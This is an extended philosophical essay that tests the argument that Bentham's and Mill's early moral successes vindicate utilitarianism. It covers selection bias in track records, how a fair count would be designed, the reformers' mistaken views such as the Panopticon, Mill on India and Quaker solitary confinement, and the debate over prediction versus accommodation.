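Someone who uses the strong method is 32 times as likely to end up with a perfect record as someone who uses the weak method. But so many more people used the weak method that it accounts for about three of the roughly five perfect records. A historian who copied the method most of these five people used would therefore choose the weak one.

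Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found something similar in business. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme predictions, a few of which come true. Likewise, someone who rejects nearly all conventional moral opinions will be far ahead of their time on some issue.

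People usually use the track record argument to judge how good a known method is. Suppose someone thinks Bentham's method has a hit rate of either 40 per cent or 20 per cent, with each equally likely. They then learn that one user of the method made five bold claims, all of which later generations accepted. Each success is twice as probable if the hit rate is 40 per cent, so if the claims were independent, the five successes multiply the odds in favour of that rate by 2⁵ = 32. The person should now be about 97 per cent sure that the hit rate is 40 per cent.

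But all five claims might follow from a single premise, for example that no bodily difference makes a being's suffering count for less. Later generations would then accept or reject all five together, depending on whether they accept the premise. The five successes would count as one, which multiplies the odds by only 2 and leaves the person about 67 per cent sure. Bentham's causes fall between these two cases. Concern for slaves, women and animals can come from that one premise, while his views on sodomy and usury both rest on the principle that the law should leave willing parties alone. If his successes rest on two independent premises, they multiply the odds by 4.

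Even these figures assume that nobody chose the user for their success. Suppose 200 people used the method and we hear only that at least one of them got five independent claims right. The chance of this is about 87 per cent if the hit rate is 40 per cent and about 6 per cent if it is 20 per cent, so the odds in favour of the higher rate go up by a factor of 14 rather than 32. If 10,000 people used the method, at least one perfect record is almost certain at either hit rate, and the factor falls to about 1.04. Knowing how many of the 10,000 had perfect records would help, because we would expect about 102 at the higher hit rate and about three at the lower.

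MacAskill could fairly reply that he did not search through thousands of utilitarians. He chose Bentham and Mill because they founded and developed the theory, and few people were using it in 1785. That puts the true figure much nearer to the factor for an unselected person. But Bentham may not have been the natural choice before his causes succeeded. In 1800 far more English readers knew the utilitarianism of William Paley, a clergyman. Cambridge students read his 1785 textbook for decades, and The Spectator was still using him in 1873 as its example of a utilitarian who relied on divine revelation. Paley condemned slavery, but he defended the English practice of threatening hundreds of minor offenders with death and hanging only some of them, so a track record argument built on him would be much less impressive.

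### What a fair count would involve

To measure a hit rate properly, researchers would have to choose the people before looking at how their claims turned out. They could, for example, take every author whose work on morals or law a leading British periodical reviewed between 1780 and 1830. That list would include Paley and many forgotten pamphleteers, whereas a modern history of reform would include mostly people whose views later prevailed. But a list based on reviews would miss Bentham's essay on sodomy, because he never published it. Researchers could search private papers as well, but libraries are much more likely to have kept the papers of people who became famous, so this would partly restore the bias the list was meant to remove.

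Next, they would list each author's claims and use evidence from the time to decide which were bold. Vacchablogga notes that Kant's supporters would want to include his general claims about dignity and autonomy, while his critics would pick his views on suicide and organ donation. One way to settle this is to count only claims about particular practices, such as whether the law should allow divorce. This treats every author alike, though Kantians could reasonably complain that it leaves out what they value most. Claims that follow from the same premise should count once, or at least carry less weight, as should a claim that many followers copied from one teacher.

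The researchers should then publish the list and the scoring rules before anyone starts scoring. One group would read the authors' arguments, with names and conclusions removed, and classify the methods. This group would have to adopt a rule for cases like Stephen's without knowing whom it helps. A second group would see only the claims, without authors or arguments, and mark each one as accepted, rejected or still in dispute in a stated set of countries at a stated date. The blinding would be imperfect, since many readers would recognise Bentham's question about whether animals can suffer. But it would stop a scorer from judging a favourite philosopher's less famous claims too generously.

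The track record has to include the failures, including causes like eugenics that won for a while. It should also list separately the questions on which each author agreed with the majority, because the hit rate alone would hide people like Stephen.

All this takes a lot of work and a fairly large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40 and 20 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 independent bold claims for each method. Bentham and Mill together may not have made that many, if claims that share a premise count as one. Lifchits and colleagues describe a design for rare outcomes that takes less work, in which researchers combine many of the known successes with a random sample of the failures and correct for the difference in sampling. They would still need a reasonably complete list of failures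 to sample from.

MacAskill's interview and Markovits's lecture give examples but no such count. Vacchablogga excuses MacAskill because he was speaking informally and had much else to cover.

### Whether a suggestive record needs a count

Someone who calls the record suggestive, as Karnofsky does, can reasonably say that it doesn't need to meet this standard. People usually take advice from friends without a controlled study of how good their advice is. Asking who is harmed by a practice also takes little effort, so even weak evidence that the question has helped before is reason enough to ask it. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell's textbook recommends checking one's moral views against utilitarian principles, and this would still be reasonable even if Bentham's successes only doubled the odds that his method is good.

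The same reasoning supports checking one's views against other methods. The Quakers' successes are a reason to ask whether one is profiting from someone else's wrongdoing, and Condorcet's are a reason to ask whether a law violates anyone's rights. A selected list can show that a method can find errors most people miss, which is enough to justify consulting it. But ranking one method above another, or following it when all the others disagree, requires knowing how often it raises false alarms, which a list of successes leaves out.

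## The dissenters' mistaken views

Some of the errors that belong in a fair count say much more about the method than others. A person can get a sum wrong by using a bad rule, by copying down a wrong number or by guessing instead of working it out. Only the bad rule would mislead everyone else who used it. A dissenter's errors divide in much the same way, with a fourth kind for views that history has not finished judging:

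1. The dissenter didn't apply the method, and a prejudice of the time survived.
2. The dissenter applied the method to false beliefs about the facts.
3. The dissenter applied the method correctly, and the method itself led to the error.
4. The view looks mistaken now, but later generations may accept it.

A dissenter's mistaken conclusion can come from a faulty method or from false beliefs about the facts. If the conclusion would still have been wrong had those beliefs been true, the method was at fault.

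An error that survived because nobody applied the method is evidence about how much the method helps, since a method can't expose an error if nobody thinks to use it there. But such an error isn't evidence about whether the method is sound.

This sorting is easy to abuse, because an admirer can nearly always find a false fact or a neglected step to blame. One safeguard is that if we excuse a dissenter's error because the evidence was poor, we should also give less credit for a correct conclusion that rested on poor evidence, such as Bentham's comparison of Greek soldiers with Scottish ones.

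Bentham's defence of killing infants who would otherwise live in suffering belongs with the undecided views. Since 2005, Dutch doctors have been able to expect no prosecution for ending the life of a newborn whose suffering is unbearable and hopeless, provided the parents consent and other strict conditions are met. Few countries have followed. Almost nobody defends what Bentham wrote about the newborn children of unmarried mothers.

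### Las Casas and the African slave trade

Bartolomé de las Casas (1484–1566) was a Spanish priest who in 1514 gave up the Native people forced to work for him and spent the rest of his life defending the peoples of the Americas against the settlers. In 1516 he suggested to the Spanish government that settlers use Black and other slaves in the mines instead of Native people. He made a similar proposal in 1518, and that year the Crown licensed the shipment of 4,000 Africans.

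Las Casas explained in his *History of the Indies* why he had supported importing enslaved Africans. The Native people of the Caribbean were dying in enormous numbers, and settlers had told him that they would release their Native workers if they could import Africans. He assumed that the Portuguese had captured these Africans in just wars, which most Europeans then accepted as a lawful way to acquire slaves. He later learned that Portuguese raiders had captured them unjustly. He wrote that the captivity of Black people was "as unjust as that of the Indians", and that he was not sure his ignorance would excuse him before God.

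His defenders point out that Spaniards had been bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean since the first years of the century, so he did not start the trade. That means his advice did less harm, but the advice was just as bad.

Las Casas mostly reasoned from a false belief about the facts. But for decades he accepted what the Portuguese said about Africans, even though he had not trusted the settlers' account of how they acquired Native slaves. He knew none of what Woolman would later insist that buyers know about captives, and he seems not to have looked into it until long after 1518. When he did, the reasoning he had used for Native people led him directly to the right answer. His retraction did not appear in print until 1875.

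### Mill and India

Mill worked for many years for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that his limit on coercion did not apply to what he called backward societies. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he wrote, as long as it aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it. In an essay published the same year, he argued that barbarous nations would probably benefit from being "conquered and held in subjection by foreigners".

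Mill thought Indian princes lived in luxury and kept their peasants poor and ignorant, and that the East India Company could give those peasants justice and schooling until they were ready to govern themselves. He attributed differences between peoples to their history and circumstances, so he did not think Indians were naturally inferior. Scarre points out in *Utilitarianism and Evil* that Mill never visited India. Mill also believed that Britain intervened abroad almost entirely for unselfish reasons.

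Scarre finds several faults in Mill's calculation. Mill put too little value on self-government and dismissed ways of life he did not understand. He overlooked that treating people as incompetent holds back their development, and ignored what unchecked power does to the people who hold it.

Most of Mill's errors here are factual mistakes or omissions. But suppose the Company's rule really had made Indians happier than any government of their own would have. A utilitarian would have to approve of it, while anyone who thinks no people may rule another without consent would still object, and would fault Mill's theory as well as his information. The Company's actual record was much worse than Mill's argument required. In 1837 and 1838, while he was drafting dispatches in London, a famine in northern India killed about 800,000 people under the Company's rule.

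Mill's defenders can point to his opposition to British colonial violence. In 1865 Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, put down a riot with reprisals in which almost 500 Black people died. Mill chaired the committee that tried to have Eyre prosecuted for murder. He also protested against British atrocities after the Indian rebellion of 1857, and he attacked slavery and the idea that one race is born to serve another.

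Mill's own principles also count against his colonialism. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he argued that men could not know what women were naturally capable of, because they had seen only women who lived under men's power. The same argument applies to British officials who judged Indians unfit to govern themselves. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he warned that a nation ruling another may keep it as "a human cattle-farm" for its own profit. He concluded that India needed expert administrators rather than a minister answerable to the British Parliament. But the expert administrators, who had once included Mill, didn't answer to Indians either. He also held that despotism was justified only if it improved people's lives, but he left the rulers to judge whether it did.

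Mill's error about India was therefore mainly a failure to apply his method, though false beliefs contributed. This counts in the method's favor, because someone can reject his view of India without giving up his reasons for women's equality. But learning to reason as he did may not prevent such errors. Hardly anyone has understood the method better, and he had three decades of reports from India to apply it to.

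### Bentham on votes for women

Bentham rightly concluded that women should have the vote, but left women's suffrage out of the constitution he published. In 1789 he drafted a constitution for France that gave the vote to men and women who could read. In a manuscript of the 1820s he wrote that no reason consistent with general utility could be given for excluding women. But his *Constitutional Code* of 1830 excludes them, along with minors and people who cannot read, and gives no reason.

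*The interests of women in Bentham's late constitutional thought* (de Champs, 2022) quotes his explanation from the manuscript. Bentham wrote that prejudices do not disappear suddenly and that "it would be idle to propose" something nobody would accept. Most of the scholars de Champs discusses treat the exclusion as a tactical retreat. Terence Ball disagrees and thinks it also came from a belief that women were inferior.

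In his *Introduction*, Bentham described women as commonly inferior to men in knowledge and "strength of intellectual powers". But he blamed the difference on how men treated them, and complained that tyranny had "taken advantage of its own wrong" by using the ignorance it produced as an excuse for more tyranny. Still, he would have kept women out of the legislature because he thought mixing the sexes there would lead to "confusion and ridicule". He gave no evidence for this, so it sounds like an ordinary prejudice of his time.

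If the retreat was tactical, Bentham did apply his method to the question of whether speaking up would do any good. His answer depended on the assumption that a hopeless proposal achieves nothing. In 1867 Mill moved an amendment in Parliament to give women the vote. He lost, as everyone expected, but 73 members voted with him and campaigners formed suffrage societies in several cities. Bentham may still have been right about the 1820s, when most men couldn't vote. But people who follow his method and weigh the effects of speaking will sometimes keep a correct conclusion to themselves, so nobody else benefits from it.

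### The Panopticon and the pauper houses

Bentham spent more of his life on a plan for a prison than on any of the causes his admirers list. *Panopticon; or The Inspection-House*, a series of letters from 1787, describes a circular building with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the centre. Blinds on the lodge would stop prisoners from seeing whether anyone was inside. Bentham wrote that an inspector would ideally watch each prisoner at every moment, but since that was impossible, the next best thing was for prisoners to believe that someone might be watching.

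He defended the plan largely by pointing to the suffering it would prevent. Guards who could see a prisoner's every movement would have no excuse for chaining him. The head keeper could watch the guards as easily as the prisoners, so the guards could not abuse anyone in secret. The public could walk in and see everything. This would have been an improvement in many ways on the filthy, overcrowded prisons of the time.

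Bentham also wanted to hand the prison to a private contractor. The contractor would keep it for life as long as he behaved well, have nearly every power he asked for, and publish his accounts on oath. Bentham hoped to be the contractor himself, as a hostile column in The Independent notes. He relied on publicity to keep the contractor honest, but he had a strong personal motive for believing this would work.

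The last letter extends the plan to schools. Bentham himself stated the objections well. Constant watching might crush a child's mind, give a schoolmaster more power than any despot, and result in "constructing a set of machines under the similitude of men". He replied that the only real question was whether the children would be happier, and wrote, "call them machines: so they were but happy ones, I should not care."

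Bentham called this letter a *jeu d'esprit*, and warned that anyone who set up such a school would need to be very sure of the master. But the reply follows from his theory, which values only happiness. Anyone who thinks the school would wrong the children even if they really were happy must conclude that the method can produce errors even when someone applies it correctly.

This error came from the same step as his success on sodomy. In 1785 he set aside people's horror because they could not say who suffered, and here he set aside another kind of horror for the same reason. The important difference is that the men had chosen what they did, while the pupils would have had no choice. But the harm test gives choice no weight of its own. In the essay on sodomy, the partners' willingness mattered as a sign that neither was in pain. Someone who values freedom for its own sake, as Condorcet did,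 can defend the men and object to the school.

In the late 1790s Bentham applied the inspection principle to people who had committed no crime. According to *Bentham's Scheme*, he wanted a private company to build 250 workhouses, each for about 2,000 poor people. Together they would have held half a million people, about one in 18 of the population of England and Wales.

Quinn (1997), in *The Fallacy of Non-Interference*, explains how the plan was to pay for itself. Adults who asked for help would have to work for it, and most would leave once they found a job. The profit would come from children, whom the company would keep as apprentices from age four until 21, with lessons only on Sundays. Bentham wrote that the public could fairly take "the utmost profit" from a child's labour that was consistent with the child's health and lasting welfare.

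Bentham had serious reasons for his plan. Many labourers could not earn enough to feed more than two children, and he wanted to guarantee that nobody would starve. When people praised the happy homes of the poor, he answered that "no child will ever live happily after it is dead." He also planned free medical care, savings banks and a newspaper of job vacancies to keep people out of the workhouse. Quinn grants that the child labour is repellent today, but argues that somebody was always going to shape these children, and that critics should compare the plan with what would otherwise have happened to them, which for many was hunger and no schooling. Bentham usually said that the company should take children only with their parents' consent, though he also considered requiring a family to hand over one child in exchange for help.

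Prejudice accounts for part of the error. Bentham wrote in his book on usury that the poor man "knows what is his interest as well as" richer people do, but in his later writings on poor relief he said that the lower orders should be treated as children, and guarded against "as enemies" because of their ignorance and violence. Quinn tries to reconcile these views by arguing that Bentham wanted to reform only children and a minority of adults who could not manage their own lives. Quinn's account describes most of the plan but doesn't explain the remark about enemies.

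The rest of the error comes from adding up benefits across people. Each child would work for seventeen years to help fund security for everyone who was destitute, without a tax on the rich. Unlike his successes on sodomy and women's votes, the plan depends completely on trading some people's losses for other people's gains, so it counts against utilitarianism more than against the habit of asking who is harmed. A utilitarian can reply that Bentham got the sum wrong. He held that a pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, so taxing the rich would probably have reduced happiness less than putting four-year-olds to work.

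Arneil (2021), in *Jeremy Bentham: Pauperism, Colonialism, and Imperialism*, connects Bentham's plan to improve paupers by putting them to work in supervised settlements with his support for settler colonies. In Arneil's view, Bentham opposed ruling other peoples from a distance but favoured colonies that promised to improve land and people from within. Late in life he backed a plan to settle South Australia but said very little about the Aboriginal people who already lived there. He therefore failed to take the first step of his own test, which is to list everyone a practice could hurt.

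### Quaker schools for Native American children

In 1869 President Ulysses Grant began putting Quakers and other religious groups in charge of many Native American reservations. Quakers ran about 30 day and boarding schools for Native children in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Teachers at many such schools cut the children's hair, gave them English names and stopped them from speaking their own languages.

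The Quakers who supported these schools believed they were saving lives. The army was at war with several Native nations, and many white Americans openly hoped that Native people would die out. These Quakers thought Native children would survive only if they learned English, farming and Christianity. Lawrie Tatum, a Quaker who served as government agent to the Kiowa and Comanche, called his memoir *Our Red Brothers*.

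Some Native leaders had asked for schooling, as a defender could point out. In 1791 the Seneca leader Cornplanter asked Philadelphia Quakers to educate several boys, including his son. But he chose this for his own family and did not ask anyone to erase what the boys already knew, whereas by the 1890s federal officials could withhold food from families who kept their children at home.

The schools were partly a failure to apply the Golden Rule and partly a failure of the rule itself. The Quakers would never have let another church take their children and raise them outside their faith. Yet a sincere Quaker could have used the rule to defend the schools, saying that if he were ignorant of the truth, he would want someone to teach it to his children. The rule allows this answer because it lets people keep their own convictions when they imagine being someone else.

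Woolman had avoided the mistake a century earlier. When he travelled to a Native town in Pennsylvania in 1763, he wrote that he hoped to "receive some instruction from them". In 2024 Alaskan Quakers apologised in Kake, a Tlingit village where Quakers had once run a school.

### Solitary confinement in Pennsylvania

In 1787 a group of Philadelphians, many of them Quakers, formed a society to relieve the suffering of prisoners. They wrote in its constitution that duties of benevolence "are not cancelled by the follies or crimes of our fellow creatures", and they looked for punishments that would restore prisoners "to virtue and happiness". Jails at the time crowded men, women and children together, and the law still relied heavily on whipping and hanging. The society's members thought that prisoners crowded together corrupted one another, and that a prisoner alone with work and a Bible might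 listen to his conscience.

Pennsylvania added solitary cells to a Philadelphia jail in 1790. In 1829 it opened Eastern State Penitentiary, where every prisoner lived, worked and exercised alone. Prisoners wore hoods when guards moved them, so that they would neither see nor be seen. About 300 prisons around the world later copied its plan.

Quakers had help. The society's first president was an Episcopal bishop, and the legislature paid for the prison. But Roberts Vaux, a Quaker and one of the new system's most influential advocates, had written biographies of Benjamin Lay and Anthony Benezet. He admired the Quaker opponents of slavery more than almost anyone did, and he thought he was continuing their work.

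The passage of Matthew that Woolman quoted on his title page also includes prisoners among those whom Christians must help. Quakers who had objected that masters kept slaves from God believed that the noise and bad company of a jail did the same to criminals. Their concern for the inner life led them both to free slaves and to lock criminals up alone.

Evidence against solitary confinement existed before Eastern State opened. In 1821 the prison at Auburn, New York, put about 80 men in solitary cells without work. Within a year or so five had died and others had lost their minds, and the governor pardoned many of the rest. Gustave de Beaumont and Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American prisons for the French government, wrote that such isolation "does not reform, it kills". Supporters of the Pennsylvania system answered that their prisoners would have work and regular visitors. This was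 reasonable, but they hadn't tested it before the state built a prison for hundreds of people.

Charles Dickens visited Eastern State in 1842 and talked with the prisoners. He was sure that the system's founders had meant well but did not know what they were doing. He judged its effect on the mind "immeasurably worse than any torture of the body". Pennsylvania did not formally abandon the system until 1913. In 2015 the United Nations adopted rules that forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row.

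The Quakers' method of moral reasoning led them to a false belief about what solitary confinement does to prisoners. The moral question seems to depend on that belief, since few people would object to a short period alone that really did leave prisoners happier and kinder. Quakers knew from their own worship that silence can bring a person closer to God, but a Quaker at worship sits in silence by choice, for an hour or two, among friends. Trusting inward experience had served Woolman well when he felt uneasy about selling a woman, but it was a poor way to predict what years alone would do to a stranger in a cell. Even someone who used the method carefully could easily have made the same prediction.

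Bentham's method did little better at first. In the letters of 1787 he also wanted each prisoner kept alone, and his main argument that solitude reforms people was that hardly anyone disputed it. In a postscript of 1791 he gave up solitary cells in favour of shared ones. According to The Independent, he did so because separate cells cost too much. He also wrote in the postscript that solitude, combined with darkness and a poor diet, is "torture in effect". He had therefore begun to ask what solitude did to prisoners, but the saving might have changed his mind even if he had not.

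Elizabeth Fry, an English Quaker, came to oppose long solitary confinement. She believed in the inner light as firmly as Vaux did, but she had spent years visiting the women in London's Newgate prison, reading to them and hearing about their lives. Dickens had also talked with prisoners, and Las Casas changed his mind about African slavery when he learned what had happened to the captives. Neither the Golden Rule nor Bentham's harm test, as their users stated them, includes asking the people affected.

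## Whether the method produced the right answers

Bentham asked who was harmed by sodomy and concluded that it should be legal, as it now is in Britain. He might have reached the same conclusion without asking that question. The third premise of the track record argument is that the dissenters' method produced their successes. This premise is false if, for example, they reached their conclusions out of kindness and found their reasons later.

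### Prediction and fitting

The argument gives special weight to early success because someone building a moral theory today can adjust it to fit views that are now accepted, which Bentham could not do in 1789. Philosophers of science have long disputed the same point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys their dispute. Roughly, a theory predicts a result if it implies the result and nobody used the result to build it. It accommodates the result if the theorist built it to fit. William Whewell, a 19th-century Cambridge philosopher, thought a theory that correctly predicts something surprising must be true, because it could not have done so by chance.

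MacAskill counts good predictions in favor of Mill's ethics, but Mill rejected this kind of reasoning in science. He wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientists to make much of them.

Nine years later Mill came close to using the rule himself. Whewell had objected that Bentham's theory would make people weigh the pleasures of animals against their own. In an 1852 essay, Mill replied that he would "stake the whole question on this one issue". He predicted that as people became less selfish, they would agree that a practice is immoral if it causes animals more pain than it gives humans pleasure. The prediction was risky, but the condition about selfishness makes it much safer, because a defender can always say that anyone who still disagrees is still selfish.

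Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended the value of prediction with an imaginary coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and forecasts heads for the 100th. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same sequence, but we would trust the second person's forecast of the last toss far more. A guesser would have had one chance in 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, of getting those 99 right. Even if only one forecaster in a trillion had a reliable way of predicting coins, we could be almost certain that this was one of them.

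In Maher's analysis, someone's correct forecasts of coin tosses are evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method. This helps people who use the dissenters' record to defend a way of reasoning rather than a whole moral theory. But Maher's forecaster makes many forecasts and isn't picked out afterwards for being right, and neither is true of Bentham.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now the person who watched them can see the pattern too, and we trust both forecasts about equally. If one simple principle clearly underlies both the abolition of slavery and votes for women, someone who notices it today may have nearly as much reason to trust it as someone who held it in 1789.

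The economist John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special value of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible. On his view, a reader who can judge Bentham's arguments gains nothing from knowing when Bentham wrote them.

The date can still help a reader who cannot tell whether somebody has fudged a theory. Chemists once thought that burning substances gave off phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Other people could see that this was a fudge, but the person who makes a fudge is often a poor judge of it. Fudges are probably harder to see in moral theories, because almost any clause implying that women should vote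 will seem natural to a reader who grew up with women voting.

But the date is only a rough guide to what matters most, which is whether the theorist used the result to build the theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, and many philosophers still count it in favour of general relativity because he did not build the theory around it. A theorist can also use a result before most people accept it. Bentham had no reason to fit his theory to the prevailing opinions of 1789, but he could have fitted it to unpopular opinions he already held.

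Even a theory that nobody fudged may need help to reach the right answer. The philosopher of science John Worrall separates the core of a theory from the details that scientists adjust. Copernicus's core idea, that the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun, implies that a planet will sometimes appear to move backwards as the Earth passes it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to each planet's path to explain this.

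Votes for women do not follow this directly from utilitarianism. In 1820 James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father and Bentham's close ally, argued from utilitarian premises that women did not need the vote because their fathers and husbands already shared their interests. William Thompson, another utilitarian, wrote a book-length reply with Anna Wheeler in 1825, and both Bentham and the younger Mill thought James Mill was wrong. They all wanted the greatest happiness but disagreed about whether men could be relied on to look after women, so the successful prediction depended on judging men correctly as well as on the principle of utility.

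### Which part of the theory did the work

Vacchablogga examines two versions of the argument. The weaker only ranks utilitarianism above Kant's ethics. The stronger concludes that utilitarianism is true, because its truth would best explain the early utilitarians' successes. But there are other possible explanations. Happiness may be only one good among several, and promoting it may usually promote the others. Or there may be things that nobody should do to a person even for the greater good. Giving women the vote doesn't violate any such limit, so a theory that ignores these limits still gets that question right. If either explanation is correct, utilitarianism is false but fairly close to the truth, which its defenders could accept. They would find it harder to accept a third explanation, that utilitarianism is badly wrong and Bentham and Mill succeeded because they refused to draw arbitrary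 distinctions between groups of people.

That refusal does not explain every success. Bentham opposed the death penalty, for example, which has little to do with arbitrary distinctions. A critic could explain each success separately, but Vacchablogga points out that this starts to look less plausible than one explanation that covers them all. But other theories besides utilitarianism can offer such an explanation. Condorcet, who argued from natural rights, also opposed the death penalty.

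Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories that predicted well and turned out to be false. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for Neptune even though they assumed the wrong distance between it and the Sun. A common response is to credit only the parts of a theory that produced the successful prediction. Critics reply that we may know some part is true without knowing which.

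In ethics we can at least remove one part of a theory and see whether the conclusion still follows. If we remove the equal counting of everyone's interests from Bentham's theory, his arguments for women's votes and for protecting animals fail. If we allow that an act can be bad without making anyone worse off, he can no longer infer that sodomy isn't bad from the fact that it hurts nobody. But if we remove the adding up of benefits and harms across people, his conclusion about sodomy becomes easier to reach, because the disgust of a million strangers no longer counts as one large harm. The successes therefore support equal concern and the requirement that a bad act make someone worse off, both of which many opponents of utilitarianism accept.

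Kant held that every rational being has dignity, which also leaves no room for arbitrary distinctions between men and women. If Bentham reached his views on women by rejecting such distinctions, he was applying an idea that Kant shared but did not apply to women. Animals are a better test of the two theories, because the theories disagree about them. Kant thought that we have no duties to animals, and that cruelty to them is wrong because of what it does to our own character. Bentham's theory does better here for anyone who thinks that an animal's pain matters for its own sake.

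### What other people in Bentham's time thought

Bentham may also have been lucky to be born in England. The Irish parliament had outlawed some kinds of cruelty to livestock by 1635, and Massachusetts had done so by 1641. The English writer Margaret Cavendish (1623–1673) asked whether man, who hunts other animals to death, is not crueller than any bird of prey. In 1751 William Hogarth engraved the story of a boy who torments animals and grows up to commit murder. Bentham later cited the danger of such a progression as one reason to outlaw cruelty to animals.

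In *A Dissertation on the Duty of Mercy* (1776), a book against cruelty to animals, the clergyman Humphrey Primatt wrote that "pain is pain", whether a man or a beast suffers it. He also argued that a white man's colour gives him no right to tyrannise over a black man, and that a man's mental powers likewise give him no right to torment a beast that lacks them. Bentham printed much the same comparison four years later. Primatt based his on God's mercy, so a person could reach it without utilitarianism.

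Women had English defenders too. Margaret Fell, an early Quaker leader, argued in the 1660s that women should be able to preach, and a few years later Bathsua Makin argued for educating them. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, 77 years before Mill's *The Subjection of Women*. In Germany, Wilhelm Dietler's book on justice towards animals did not appear until 1787, when Kant was 63. Perhaps utilitarianism reached the right answers because it developed in England, where humane ideas were already common.

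This explanation is weaker than it looks on women's equality and fails on sodomy. Theodor von Hippel, Kant's friend and the mayor of his city, Königsberg, anonymously published a book in 1792 calling for women to have full civil equality. Kant had this example close at hand and did not follow it. Prussia abolished the death penalty for sodomy in 1794, while England went on hanging men for it for another 41 years. If Bentham had absorbed his views from the people around him, he would have supported the death penalty for sodomy.

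The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* credits Bentham with the first systematic account of utilitarianism but traces its core insight to earlier writers. One of them, Francis Hutcheson, wrote in 1725 that the best action produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers. He later argued that animals have a right not to suffer useless pain, and he criticised hereditary slavery. This is some evidence that the idea tends to lead people toward such views, though Hutcheson also thought that human beings have a moral sense and should trust it.

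A broader social change could have produced both Bentham's theory and the reforms. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the Harvard psychologist and philosopher Greene describes how trade in the 18th century brought peoples with different customs together and gave money and power to an educated class with reasons to question kings and churches. Science meanwhile encouraged people to look for universal laws. In Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, Greene says it is no accident that people took up Bentham and Kant as their societies became richer, more educated and more democratic. He offers this in support of moral reasoning. But if the same change also made slavery and the subjection of women harder to defend, Bentham's theory may not have caused the reforms.

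### Sympathies first, reasons afterwards

By his own account, Bentham became interested in the wrongs done to women at 11 and discovered the principle of utility at 20. He later wrote far more sophisticated arguments for women's equality, but he leaned that way before he had the theory. He was also so fond of both cats and mice that he complained it was hard to reconcile the two affections. On women and animals, the theory may have given him a way to defend what he already felt.

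Mill's case differs because others chose his theory for him. His father and Bentham planned his education, and he embraced utilitarianism at about 15, when he first read Bentham's work on legislation. But he did not inherit his support for women's votes from his father, who had taught the opposite. Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that he held his views on women's equality before he met Harriet Taylor, whom he later married and who influenced much of his work. His support for women's votes is therefore better evidence for the method than Bentham's support is, though Bentham's agreement may have encouraged him.

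Even a sincere account of one's reasons can be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people memorised pairs of words and then named a laundry detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. When asked why, hardly any of them mentioned the words. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

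A philosopher can do the same thing at greater length. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* opens with a passage in which Kant says that the wrongness of masturbation strikes everyone who thinks of it, but that it is "not so easy to produce a rational demonstration", which he then produced. The title comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who joked that Kant had set out to prove ordinary people right in a way that would baffle them.

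Bentham reported starting, much as Kant did, with a strong distaste for sodomy and no argument to justify it. Kant kept his verdict and looked until he found an argument for it. Bentham gave up the verdict when he could not find one, as someone would if their conclusions depended on their reasons. He did less well on masturbation, where he accepted the reason doctors gave for condemning it.

If the dissenters' sympathies did come first, Karnofsky's fallback is that the kind of person drawn to these ideas deserves a hearing today, whatever explains the record. That is reasonable if the same kind of person is still drawn to them. In 1785 hardly anyone was a utilitarian, and Bentham had to work out most of the theory himself. Today a student can learn it in a lecture and find a movement to join. Some of these students may share Bentham's sympathies, but others may simply enjoy tidy theories,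 as some of his contemporaries probably did. Mill also fits the fallback badly, because his father's choice, not his own temperament, first brought him to utilitarianism.

### Why a few principles might do better

So far the evidence concerns whether the method did work. Karnofsky also explains why it should. He thinks that our intuitions about particular cases go wrong in several ways:

- **Convenience.** People believe what suits them, for instance that their own nation or sex matters more.
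- **Custom.** They follow the people around them, who may have started from what suited them.
- **Disgust.** They feel repelled by someone and take this as a sign that the person has done wrong.
- **Complexity.** Faced with a policy that affects millions, they picture one person it would hurt and judge it by that.

Nobody can check every intuition for all these faults. But if we derive our views from a few principles, we can examine each principle for years and choose the ones that seem least likely to be distorted. Karnofsky compares this to the way judges apply written rules to everyone instead of doing what feels right in each case, which leaves less room for their moods and interests.

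Statisticians have a precise version of this idea. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every data point will follow the errors as well as the real pattern, and will predict new points badly. This is called overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

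Here k is the number of features the modeller can adjust. The first term is higher when the fit is closer, and the second subtracts one for each adjustable feature. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober used this result to explain why a record of successful prediction can count in a theory's favour. If we can't inspect how someone built a theory, successful predictions are a sign that they did not overfit it.

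A moral theory that matched every intuition of 1785 would have needed exceptions for women and foreigners and a special rule about sodomy. A simple theory cannot include all of these, so it will contradict some common opinions, and the hope is that those opinions are the mistaken ones. The comparison with overfitting in statistics is only an analogy, though, because nobody knows how to count the adjustable features of a moral theory.

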